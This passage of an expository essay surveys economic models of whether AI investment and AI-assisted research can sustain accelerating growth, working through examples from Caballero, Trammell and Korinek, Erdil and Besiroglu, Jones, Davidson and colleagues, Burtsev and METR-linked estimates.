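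To show what he means by a market settling, he imagines demand for socks quadrupling overnight. Socks become expensive for a while, manufacturers build more factories, and the price returns roughly to normal. The extra socks don't create more demand for socks, but he argues that extra AGIs would create more demand for AGIs. He made a similar contrast with hammers. If a trillion of them appeared in a town, people would have to find a way to get rid of them, whereas extra AGIs could look for new opportunities themselves.

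One commenter replied that ordinary supply and demand can handle this. Both curves move to the right, so the quantity rises, and the price depends on which curve moves further. Byrnes objected that this treats each movement as a one-time shift. If either curve stopped moving, the other would eventually settle, but with AGI each keeps the other moving. In a later discussion, another commenter pointed out that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while supply, demand and price all keep changing.

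These positions are closer than they sound. In the demand-curve example, each level of cost has its own stopping point, so the stopping point keeps moving if the cost keeps falling. Byrnes adds that this movement might not slow down, because AGI itself would both lower costs and create new uses. He says the price at any time depends on which of these happens faster, but he doesn't estimate the speed of either.

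Another reply was that the two principles use different units for price. A chip's price should rise relative to the value the chip can produce, until marginal cost equals marginal value, but fall relative to the whole economy as factories make more chips. The principles contradict each other only if the value of one capable worker stays a roughly constant share of the economy. If the economy grows enormously, a chip can be expensive relative to the value it produces and cheap relative to the economy. This weakens the paradox about prices, but it accepts the explosive growth that Byrnes predicts.

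The objection about scarce resources is more damaging. Electricity, chips and the materials for making them could become more expensive as AI expands, which would raise marginal cost. Byrnes answered that people or AGIs would redesign products to avoid whatever was scarce. He argued that brains show sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a human-level computer, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. The commenter agreed that such problems were solvable but thought the solutions would involve many sequential steps. The slowest input would then set the pace. A company deciding whether to buy another server this year has to consider this year's electricity price, even if someone will eventually find a substitute.

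Another difficulty is where the extra demand would come from. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a later version of Byrnes's argument, one reader cited Say's law, the idea that people pay for one product by producing others, and asked where the resources for all this new supply would come from. Byrnes replied that a growing human population both produces and buys more, and that a growing population of AGIs would do the same.

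A second reader answered that people buy some things for their own sake, and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes suggested that AGIs could spend money on ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos does with his rocket company. The reader replied that this works if the person paying doesn't expect a financial return. If every listed company put all its money into rockets, investors would have to write down the value of their shares. Likewise, AI companies can sell services to one another for a while, but eventually someone outside the chain has to want the result enough to pay for it.

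*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) formally models a similar race. AI solves a share z of the problems it attempts, and each solved problem is worth 1. Before AI can attempt a problem, an entrepreneur has to turn a messy need into a clear task at a cost C, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If C is lower than z, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until they have used all the available computing power, which then rents for z − C. With z at 0.6 and C at 0.2, the rent is 0.4. If C is as high as z, nobody creates new tasks, and once there is more computing power than existing tasks can use, its rent falls to zero.

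Garicano keeps C constant, so the marginal value of a server stays at 0.4 however many are added. Monroe's assumption would correspond to a C that rises because entrepreneurs prepare the easiest tasks first. Garicano also takes the amount of computing power as given. Suppose instead that computing power costs 0.3 a unit to supply and that C rises gradually from 0.2. Suppliers would stop adding it when C reached 0.3, because the rent would have fallen to the 0.3 cost of supply. So the disagreement between Monroe and Byrnes depends partly on whether preparing the next task for AI gets harder or easier as AI spreads.

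The model also includes AI that can't work without people. If every task needs a person's judgement, accountability or physical help, and computing power is plentiful, human time is the scarce input. All the income goes to workers and computing power earns nothing. In this case, the AI industry stops growing when no more human hours are available, however many problems remain. Byrnes avoids this limit by assuming AI that can do everything a capable adult can, so his argument is closer to Monroe's AGI criticality than to economic criticality.

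### Does twice the computing power earn twice the revenue?

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes a simpler argument for rapid growth. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers, which "naively" should earn almost twice as much revenue. Companies use about half their chips for training, so doubling the total also produces smarter models, which should raise revenue further. The companies then spend the money on more chips.

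The first step, in which twice the work brings in 1.9 times the revenue, assumes that the price falls by no more than 5%. Along a fixed demand curve with constant price elasticity ε, doubling the quantity multiplies revenue by 2^(1 − 1/ε). Revenue doesn't change if the elasticity is 1, rises by 41% if it is 2, and rises by 74% if it is 5. To reach 1.9 times the revenue, the elasticity has to be about 13.5.

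Smarter models could make up the difference by shifting the demand curve. With an elasticity of 2, doubling the quantity doubles revenue if buyers also become willing to pay 41% more for each unit. The argument is plausible if each doubling of training improves the models enough, but knowing the number of chips isn't enough to establish that.

80,000 Hours notes that frontier AI companies' computing power has been growing about 3–4x a year and their revenue about 4–5x. At the midpoints, revenue rose by roughly 1.2% for every 1% increase in computing power. But these figures don't isolate the effect of computing power, because the companies also found new customers and released much better products in the same years. Revenue growth also drove some of the increase in computing power by persuading investors to pay for more.

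Software efficiency also complicates the comparison. The essay reports that the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year. If computing power grows 3.5-fold and each chip does three times as much, the amount of AI work grows about tenfold while revenue grows 4.5-fold, so the average price of a unit of work must fall by more than half each year. These figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.8 if the demand curve had stayed still, but better models and new customers shifted it outwards, so the true figure is probably lower. This very rough calculation suggests that revenue can keep pace with computing power even as the price of AI work falls quickly.

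The essay also imagines chips that cost $2 an hour to run and do the work of a human professional, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. That margin would pay for a lot of expansion, but the expansion would shrink the margin. With an elasticity of 2 and no shift in demand, the price falls from $20 to $2 when the quantity has grown 100-fold. If the quantity doubles every year, that takes less than seven years, or about thirteen if the price starts at $200. Better models or cheaper chips would postpone the stopping point.

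80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing usefulness and competition between AI companies could reduce revenue, but argues that neither has been strong enough so far to cancel the gains. AI is still a small part of the economy, so many uses remain, and a few leading companies have products good enough to sell at high prices. 80,000 Hours recognises that these high prices will last only while those companies stay ahead. If rivals catch up, competition will push the price towards the cost of supplying one more unit, leaving little to pay for research.

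The essay also describes a stopping point for AI without capable robots, much like Monroe's. 80,000 Hours says that people would eventually run out of uses for disembodied intelligence. By then, everyone might have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision, and another chip would earn less than it cost to make. 80,000 Hours and Monroe differ over how much growth would come before that point.

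## Growth models with a saturation point

A demand curve for AI work leaves out how the rest of the economy changes when AI earnings buy more machines. The machines compete with people for work, which changes wages, and they need factories, offices and equipment to work with. Growth economists account for these effects with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's total output from the capital and labour it uses. Capital here means anything people build to produce other things, from lorries to data centres.

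The return on capital, meaning the extra yearly output from one more unit of it, normally falls as capital accumulates. Ten workers, for example, gain a lot from their first ten laptops and very little from the next ten. Eventually, reinvestment only replaces what wears out. AI could change this because a machine that does a person's job adds labor as well as capital.

### A flat stretch in the return on capital

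Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, built a small model of this effect. Output is:

Y = A × C^α × N^(1 − α)

C is conventional capital, N is labour, A is overall productivity, and α is the weight of conventional capital in production. The human workforce counts as one unit of labour, and each unit of capital invested in AI adds γ more units, up to a limit on how much AI the economy can use. Caballero attributes the limit to data, computing power or the ability of organisations to adapt.

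Owners put each new unit of capital where it adds most to output. They start using AI when total capital K reaches α/((1 − α)γ), and they reach the AI capacity limit after adding (AI capacity)/(1 − α) more capital. With α = 1/3, γ = 0.5 and an AI capacity of 2, they start using AI at K = 1 and reach the limit at K = 4.

| Total capital | Conventional capital | AI capital | Labour, including AI | Output | Return on one more unit of capital |
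|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.79A | 0.53A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 0.33A |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5A | 0.33A |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2A | 0.33A |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.17A | 0.13A |

While total capital is between 1 and 4 units, the return stays at A/3. Owners put two of every three new units into AI and one into conventional equipment. Two units of AI do as much work as the whole human workforce, so labour and equipment each grow by one unit and the ratio between them doesn't change. Above 4 units, all new capital has to go into conventional equipment, and the return falls again.

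Unlike in Monroe's table, the economy saturates here because it can't absorb any more AI. AI is still cheaper than human labor, and at K = 10, one more unit of it would add 0.53A to output, four times as much as one more unit of conventional equipment. Caballero takes the capacity limit as given, so we can't use his model to estimate how far away saturation is.

Better AI doesn't move the limit either. If γ doubles to 1, owners start using AI at K = 0.5 and the flat return rises to 0.53A, but they run out of AI capacity at K = 3.5 instead of 4.

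### The reproduction condition for an economy

Whether the economy grows through the flat stretch depends on how much it saves. Caballero assumes that capital owners save a larger share as they get richer, but a constant saving rate makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that the economy reinvests a share s of its output and that a share δ of its capital wears out each year. With the numbers above, output in the flat stretch is A(K + 2)/3, so capital grows by sA(K + 2)/3 − δK a year. Dividing by K gives:

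growth rate of capital = (sA/3 − δ) + 2sA/(3K)

The last term comes from reinvested wages, and it shrinks as capital accumulates. If sA/3 is greater than δ, capital therefore approaches exponential growth at a rate of sA/3 − δ, and the yearly multiplication factor, k, approaches 1 + sA/3 − δ. The inequality sA/3 > δ is the reproduction condition for a whole economy. Each unit of capital adds A/3 to output, and the reinvested share of that has to buy more capital than wears out.

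Suppose A is 1, the saving rate is 30% and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital grows at 25% a year when K is 1 and at 10% when K is 4. With unlimited AI capacity, its growth rate would settle at 5%, which gives a k of 1.05. With a capacity of 2, the flat stretch ends long before the growth rate settles, and growth stops at a K of about 28. Without AI, growth would stop at a K of about 15, with roughly half the output.

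If 12% of capital wore out each year, the condition would fail, because reinvestment adds only 10%. Growth would then stop at K = 10 even with unlimited AI capacity.

In Caballero's model, workers spend all their wages, so only the owners' income can be reinvested. If the owners save a constant share s of that income, capital grows at a rate of sA/3 − δ throughout the flat stretch. At 5% a year, capital takes about 28 years to grow from 1 to 4. Over the same stretch, total wages stay at 2A/3, while their share of output falls from two-thirds to one-third.

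This is a counterexample to Monroe's claim that growth under economic criticality can't be exponential. Here, the marginal value of AI work stays constant for a while, even though the technology doesn't improve, because the equipment that AI works with grows as fast as the amount of AI work.

Caballero mainly asks whether investors will pay for the expansion. As owners get richer and save more, they require a lower return. Since the return on capital is flat in the middle range, the economy can have two stable states, one with little capital and no AI, and one with a lot of capital and AI in full use. Optimism can move it from the first to the second. Share prices rise, companies build more, and the resulting wealth eventually lowers interest rates enough to justify the prices. If investors lose confidence on the way, prices fall, investment collapses and the economy slides back.

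This resembles Monroe's investment criticality, except that investors' beliefs help determine whether those beliefs turn out to be right. A high enough γ removes the low resting point, so expansion is the only outcome. Government deficits, higher borrowing costs or hardware that becomes obsolete faster can remove the high resting point. Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's share prices fit the model.

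### When AI helps build AI

The owners in Caballero's model can turn any savings into AI, but in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), people have to build it. Their model has substitutable workers, whose jobs AI can do, and complementary workers, such as software architects, whom AI can't replace. Both groups can take jobs building AI, where a former data analyst might check a system's output. A third group works only outside the AI industry, in jobs that AI can't do.

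The model has two thresholds for the productivity of the AI industry. In one example, where the three groups are the same size, the thresholds are 2 and about 3.46. Below 2, nobody builds AI because the people who could build it are worth more elsewhere. Between the thresholds, ordinary firms gradually replace their substitutable workers, who move into building AI, until none are left to replace at the upper threshold.

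The table shows the value of all AI produced as a percentage of GDP in this example. The final column uses the same equations but assumes that AI can also replace substitutable workers inside the AI industry.

| Productivity of the AI industry | Only people build AI | AI helps build AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 3.46 | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 33% | 62% |

When only people build AI, adoption stops rising once AI productivity reaches 3.46, but further productivity gains still increase GDP. A 1% rise in AI productivity raises GDP by about 0.26% when productivity is 3, and by 0.33% at every level above 3.46.

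That stopping point exists because the displaced workers have moved to an industry where AI can't replace them. If AI can do their work there too, there are always more workers to replace, and each improvement also makes the next batch of AI cheaper to produce. In the example, half of the AI industry's spending goes on work AI can do. Once AI does almost all of that work, a 1% improvement yields 1% more AI directly, another 0.5% because that AI helps build more, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The effect on GDP therefore approaches 0.67% instead of 0.33%.

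This loop has a k of 0.5, so it resembles Fermi's pile below the threshold. It doubles the effect of outside improvements but can't sustain itself, because complementary workers still do half the work. Jackson and Kanik don't explain where improvements in AI come from, and nobody in their model reinvests earnings in capital. They show that AI can keep spreading without a fixed end point, which is a weaker result than showing that AI can pay for its own expansion.

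There is also no end point if substitutable workers can't get jobs building AI. They stay in their old occupations by accepting lower and lower pay, so in the example AI's share of GDP approaches a third, but AI never fully replaces them. A monopoly over AI production slows the transition in either case, because the monopolist restricts supply to keep the price up.

### From exponential to super-exponential growth

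*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what would happen if machines could replace people throughout production. In the simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The number of machines grows exponentially if A stays fixed and super-exponentially if A rises, for example by doubling in the first year and tripling in the second.

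The same thing happens in the flat stretch of Caballero's model. With a saving rate of 30% and 5% wear, growth approaches 5% a year when productivity, A, is 1 and 15% when A is 2. Doubling A triples the growth rate because wear stays at 5%.

One of Trammell and Korinek's models has the same starting threshold as Caballero's, α/((1 − α)γ), but no limit on AI capacity. General technological progress raises wages until it pays to build machines that do human work, even if those machines never improve. On this view, an economy that keeps getting richer will eventually cross the threshold, as long as such machines can be built at a finite cost.

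People might respond to rapid growth by saving less, since they expect to be much richer later. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Natural resources are a more serious limit. If production also needs land, which nobody can make more of, growth from reinvestment alone eventually stops. Improving technology can keep it going, but in their main version of this model the result is exponential growth instead of super-exponential growth:

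growth rate of output = growth rate of technology / share of income that goes to land

If technology improves by 1% a year and land receives 5% of income, output grows by 20% a year. Today about two-thirds of income goes to labour, which, like land, can't be multiplied by investment, so the same formula gives only 1.5%. Even exponential growth could therefore be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

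The limit is stricter if other inputs can't make up for scarce resources, because growth then depends on using those resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and people use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as the earth receives from sunlight.

Growth can also become super-exponential through increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains this with a standard model of ideas. An economy with twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much with its existing designs. If it also has twice as many researchers, they improve the designs that every factory uses, so output more than doubles. An economy could use its output to buy more AI workers, which it can't do with people.

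Their condition for super-exponential growth is:

a + r > 1

Here a is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of every input that investment can increase, and r is the long-run percentage rise in technology from 1% more research. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition in different notation. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the US economy, so a must be above 0.68 to meet the condition. If investment could add only equipment and buildings, a would be about 0.33 and a + r would be only 0.65. If it could also add workers, a could be as high as 0.95, even with a 5% share for land, and a + r would be 1.27.

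The value of r comes from research by people, who get in each other's way and differ in ability. Research by AI might have higher or lower returns, and how strongly AI improves itself through research is a separate question.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate when an economy could grow by more than 30% a year without any technological progress. The result depends on what it costs to build and power an AI system that does one person's work. They get about $15,000 per worker from one estimate of the human brain's computing power and the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output to grow that fast, which many countries have done.

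This is a reproduction condition with dollar figures, and it is very sensitive to the numbers used. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computation, its cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its output. If 30% of the hardware and other capital wears out each year, the required saving rate at $15,000 doubles to 40%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of demand on chip prices. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the $150,000 to less than $10,000 in a decade.

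### Training once and running many copies

AI has another source of increasing returns, because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. The research organisation Epoch AI argues that this makes AI different from human labour, since every person has to learn a job separately.

Developers can often spend more computing power on training so that a model needs less to do the same work afterwards. If T is the computing power used in training and I is the amount used to run the model, Epoch AI's formula makes output proportional to:

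I × T^c

The exponent c measures how much running cost a developer saves by training more. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested values around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. When c is 1, a company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of a model that is twice as efficient, so it gets four times as much work.

Epoch AI also describes a toy economy in which AI makes chips and uses half of them for training. The chips never wear out, and the economy starts with one unit of chips and one unit of accumulated training. With c at 1, we can solve its equations exactly:

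| Time | Chips | Increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3-fold |
| 3 | 399 | 63-fold |
| 3.14 | Infinite | – |

No real economy can have infinitely many chips, so the assumptions must fail before then. Epoch AI notes that using more computation in training to reduce the computation needed to run a model usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. Every task also needs some minimum amount of computation, and beyond some point, more training no longer helps. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns to last for a limited number of doublings. If training stopped helping but the rest of the toy economy stayed the same, its growth would become exponential.

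Epoch AI also assumes that prices stay the same. If they fall along a demand curve with constant elasticity ε, as in the earlier check of the 80,000 Hours argument, doubling the chips multiplies revenue by:

2^((1 + c)(1 − 1/ε))

When c is 1, doubling the number of chips raises revenue by 59% at an elasticity of 1.5, doubles it at 2, and multiplies it by 2.5 at 3. Revenue per chip therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 2. Below that, an AI company can have increasing returns in its data centres while each chip brings in less money than before. Economic criticality depends on revenue, so increasing returns in computing aren't enough to accelerate it.

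### Tasks that stay human

All these ways of speeding up growth work less well if people still have to do some essential tasks. The problem is related to Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' wages have to compete with those in more productive industries, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As machines make everything else cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on work that machines can't do, and that work increasingly determines how fast the economy grows.

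Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if machines did most tasks at almost no cost and people did the rest. The increase depends on the share of tasks that stay human and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. An elasticity of zero means every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks that stay human | Maximum output, elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 |
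|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The 20 in the elasticity-zero column is the limit from Monroe's example of physical criticality. Even slight substitution between tasks raises this limit a lot. As a rough guide, Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the US economy, although substitution between tasks could be harder.

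Even with these limits, growth can be very fast for a time. A 100-fold increase over 30 years would be almost 17% a year, while the same increase over a century would be less than 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the calculation assumes practically unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. If each of those tasks gets only ten times as much work as before, output can't rise more than tenfold, even with full automation.

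Steady automation can also produce ordinary growth. Trammell and Korinek discuss a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. At an elasticity of 1/2 and with plenty of capital, output grows twice as fast as the human share of tasks shrinks. If that share falls by 1% a year, the economy grows by 2% a year, close to its historical rate. The model is therefore consistent with decades of automation without accelerating growth.

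For AI companies, the more immediate problem is revenue, which in this kind of economy depends more on AI learning new tasks than on adding chips. Suppose that in the same model, with an elasticity of 1/2, machines do half the tasks and the amounts of machine and human work start out equal. Ten times as many machines would raise output by only 82%, and the machines' total income would fall by two-thirds. Machine work would be so abundant that buyers would pay very little for it, and most of the income would go to people. But if those machines also learned enough new tasks to do 90% of them, their total income would be almost ten times the starting level.

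Jones has developed this argument further under the name "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also notes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but haven't made anyone 100 million times as productive. He thinks growth could accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

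Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much automation has contributed to past growth. They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automating a task therefore raises growth mainly because machines improve faster than the people they replace. With a gap of 3 points, a machine's productivity relative to a person's grows about 2.4-fold in 30 years. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a conversation with the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

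Jones and Tonetti call these results preliminary. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different comparison. The results also depend on the assumption, stated in their slides, that newly automated tasks are, on average, the ones where labour costs are highest.

Their projections vary widely with the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a version in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even that too slow and predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

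Both sides can agree on how weak links limit growth and still disagree about how long those links will last. Trammell and Korinek point out that technology keeps creating new tasks for people, so a list of today's jobs may understate how much is left to automate. But people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and once machines have all of them, they can do any new task too. After that, people are needed only where customers want a person or the law requires one.

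## Models of feedback strength, and estimates of where AI stands

How long people remain essential depends partly on how quickly AI improves, and AI companies increasingly use AI to improve AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, but that no system can yet design and develop its successor on its own.

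Better AI makes further improvements easier to find because it can do more of the research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Growth accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. Several recent models compare these effects, and one group of economists has made a rough estimate for today's AI research.

### Break-even as a ceiling or a launch point

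Growth accelerates only if the elasticity is above 1, and exactly exponential growth is the borderline. Whether a business covers its costs is another matter. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, have a formula for reinvested capital that helps to separate the two questions:

yearly change in capital = r × K^ζ − δ × K

K is the amount of capital, and δ is the share of it that wears out each year. The first term is what the owners buy with their earnings, and the exponent ζ is the elasticity of those purchases with respect to K. The full formula also subtracts the cost of deploying AI.

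The table compares two invented industries in which 20% of capital wears out each year. The first has a ζ of 0.5 and an r of 0.4, and the second has a ζ of 1.5 and an r of 0.1.

| Capital | Yearly growth when ζ is 0.5 | Yearly growth when ζ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | −5.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | −5.9% | 8.3% |

With 4 units of capital, both industries earn just enough to replace what wears out. The first industry earns more than it needs at 2 units, so it grows, but its growth rate falls as it expands and reaches zero at 4. The second industry shrinks if it starts with less than 4 units and grows at an increasing rate if it starts with more.

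A business can therefore be above break-even while its elasticity is below 1, like the first industry at 2 units. The second industry at 2 units has an elasticity above 1 but loses money. If investors funded it past 4 units, its growth could accelerate without them. Jafari and colleagues conclude that reinvestment can make capital run away to infinity only if ζ is above 1 and the industry starts above its launch point.

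### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which technological progress depends on the number of researchers and on how advanced the technology already is. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of progress with respect to the existing level of technology is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

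AI research has a second path. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The economists multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. If the sum is above 1, algorithmic efficiency accelerates even with a fixed supply of people and chips.

The calculation also shows why fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine capable of designing better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. But if each design is much harder to improve than the last, progress would slow down even with machines doing all the research.

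Revenue adds more paths, because a company can spend it on computing power and data. Here is an invented example, where each number is the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

| Symbol | What rises | When this rises by 1% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Yearly algorithmic progress | Existing algorithmic efficiency | 0.6% |
| c | Yearly algorithmic progress | AI capability | 0.24% |
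| x | Yearly algorithmic progress | Computing power for research | 0.38% |
| e | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency | 1% |
| t | AI capability | Training computing power and data | 1.2% |
| y | Revenue | AI capability | 0.2% |

Computing power for research includes both the chips that run experiments and those that run AI researchers. The condition then has three terms:

research loop = c × e / (1 − s) = 0.24 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.60

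revenue-to-training loop = y × t = 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24

revenue-to-experiments loop = y × e × x / (1 − s) = 0.2 × 1 × 0.38 / 0.4 = 0.19

The total is 1.03, just enough for growth to accelerate. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the effect of each discovery by 2.5 to account for its help with later ones, just as a chain reaction with a k of 0.6 would turn one neutron into 2.5 in total.

Without the revenue-to-experiments loop, the total would be 0.84, and without the revenue-to-training loop it would be 0.79. If the company has trouble selling its improvements, so that 1% more capability raises revenue by only 0.1%, both revenue loops are half as strong and the total is about 0.82. The company might still be very profitable, because profit depends on how much revenue it has, while the loops depend on how much revenue rises when its AI improves.

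Investors fund much of AI laboratories' spending, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the revenue term in this formula could also represent a laboratory's whole budget. The loops would then include any money that better models attract from investors, and a total above 1 could reflect Monroe's investment criticality rather than AI paying for itself.

### Feedback across a whole economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive a more general condition, which covers research in several sectors at once. It uses a table of how each stock affects the additions to every other stock. The example above has two stocks if we treat computing power and data as one:

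| | 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 1% more computing power and data |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on yearly algorithmic progress | 0.84% | 0.668% |
| Effect on yearly purchases of computing power and data | 0.20% | 0.24% |

Neither stock can accelerate alone, since 0.84 and 0.24 are both below 1. But if algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher and the stock of computing power and data is 0.259% higher, adding across each row gives a 1.013% rise in algorithmic progress and a 0.262% rise in purchases. Each of these increases is about 1.013 times the percentage increase in the corresponding stock, so both stocks grow faster than before.

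The number 1.013 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates when this eigenvalue is above 1. It differs from the 1.03 total because it combines the loops differently, but both cross 1 at the same point.

In the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply their condition to the American-style economy of today's growth models. This requires labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI does. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, the economy's long-run growth rate would double at 8% of tasks, and growth would become explosive at 13%.

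Returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly than returns in other fields, so automating a task there contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years.

These low thresholds depend on the assumption that plentiful AI work can fairly easily make up for scarce human work. If it can't, growth gradually slows, as in Jones's argument about weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI learns new tasks quickly enough. They also point out that an economy might be barely above the threshold for many decades before anyone could tell.

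They describe explosive growth in a way that sounds very close to economic criticality. Such growth happens when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. But AI companies collect only part of that output. If AI helps a laboratory invent a cheap medicine, most of the benefit may go to patients. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments which suggest that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than the revenue they bring in. An economy could therefore meet this condition while its AI companies lost money.

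### Delay, rising difficulty and several laboratories

Burtsev breaks the research loop down differently, into things that a laboratory might be able to measure. His reproduction number is:

R = (recursive gain × operational closure) / frontier hardening

Recursive gain is how much a step in AI capability could raise later research productivity. Operational closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardening is how much harder further progress becomes after the same step. If a new system could make research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain reaches its successor and the remaining problems are 2% harder, R is (6 × 0.5) / 2, or 1.5.

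Closure can be high even when people remain involved, as in a laboratory where engineers quickly check and use what the AI produces. A fully autonomous system has low closure if most of its work fails the tests.

R doesn't depend on how fast the laboratory works. Doubling the budget brings improvements sooner, but the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner, so one can't infer R from the pace of progress. In Burtsev's reference case, with a half-year delay between an improvement and its effect on research, an R of 1.05 would make a small lead in capability double only about every 170 years if conditions stayed the same. Doubling the pace of research would cut this to about 90 years.

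The length of the development cycle limits how fast a gain can grow, however much a laboratory spends. The gain can't multiply by more than R in each cycle, so with an R of 2 and a half-year cycle it can grow at most fourfold a year.

Burtsev also simulates what happens when research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. He places AGI at 50% of the way to this limit and artificial superintelligence, or ASI, at 80%. The scenarios differ only in recursive gain:

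| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

He chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and the other values to produce different kinds of growth, so these aren't forecasts. But they show that crossing the threshold makes little difference by itself. An R that never exceeds 0.18 still brings ASI forward by 22 years. With a recursive gain of 3, R rises above 1 but falls back below it well before AGI, yet AI stays permanently ahead of where it would have been. In every scenario, R falls towards zero near the limit, unless a new method moves the limit outwards.

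Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose that each one-unit gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 units at that laboratory and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.7, but if both improve by one unit, each gains another 1.1 units. Their joint R is therefore 1.1, which is above the threshold. Burtsev calculates joint R as the dominant eigenvalue of a table like the one above, with laboratories in place of stocks.

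In one of his scenarios, three laboratories that share their advances freely get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, though none is above the threshold alone. Three secretive laboratories that each put in more effort take 6.1 years. His model leaves out a drawback of sharing, which is its effect on revenue. Once rivals have the same improvements, they compete on price, so the industry could pass the research threshold together while each company finds it harder to cover its costs.

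### Where the 15% and 9% figures come from

METR assesses the risks of frontier AI systems, so it wants to know whether AI progress will speed up. That gave its two researchers on the economists' paper a practical reason to go beyond theory. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many benchmarks to place AI systems on a common scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

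Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research could sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They get this from three quantities:

return to research × research gain per point × 6.5 > 1

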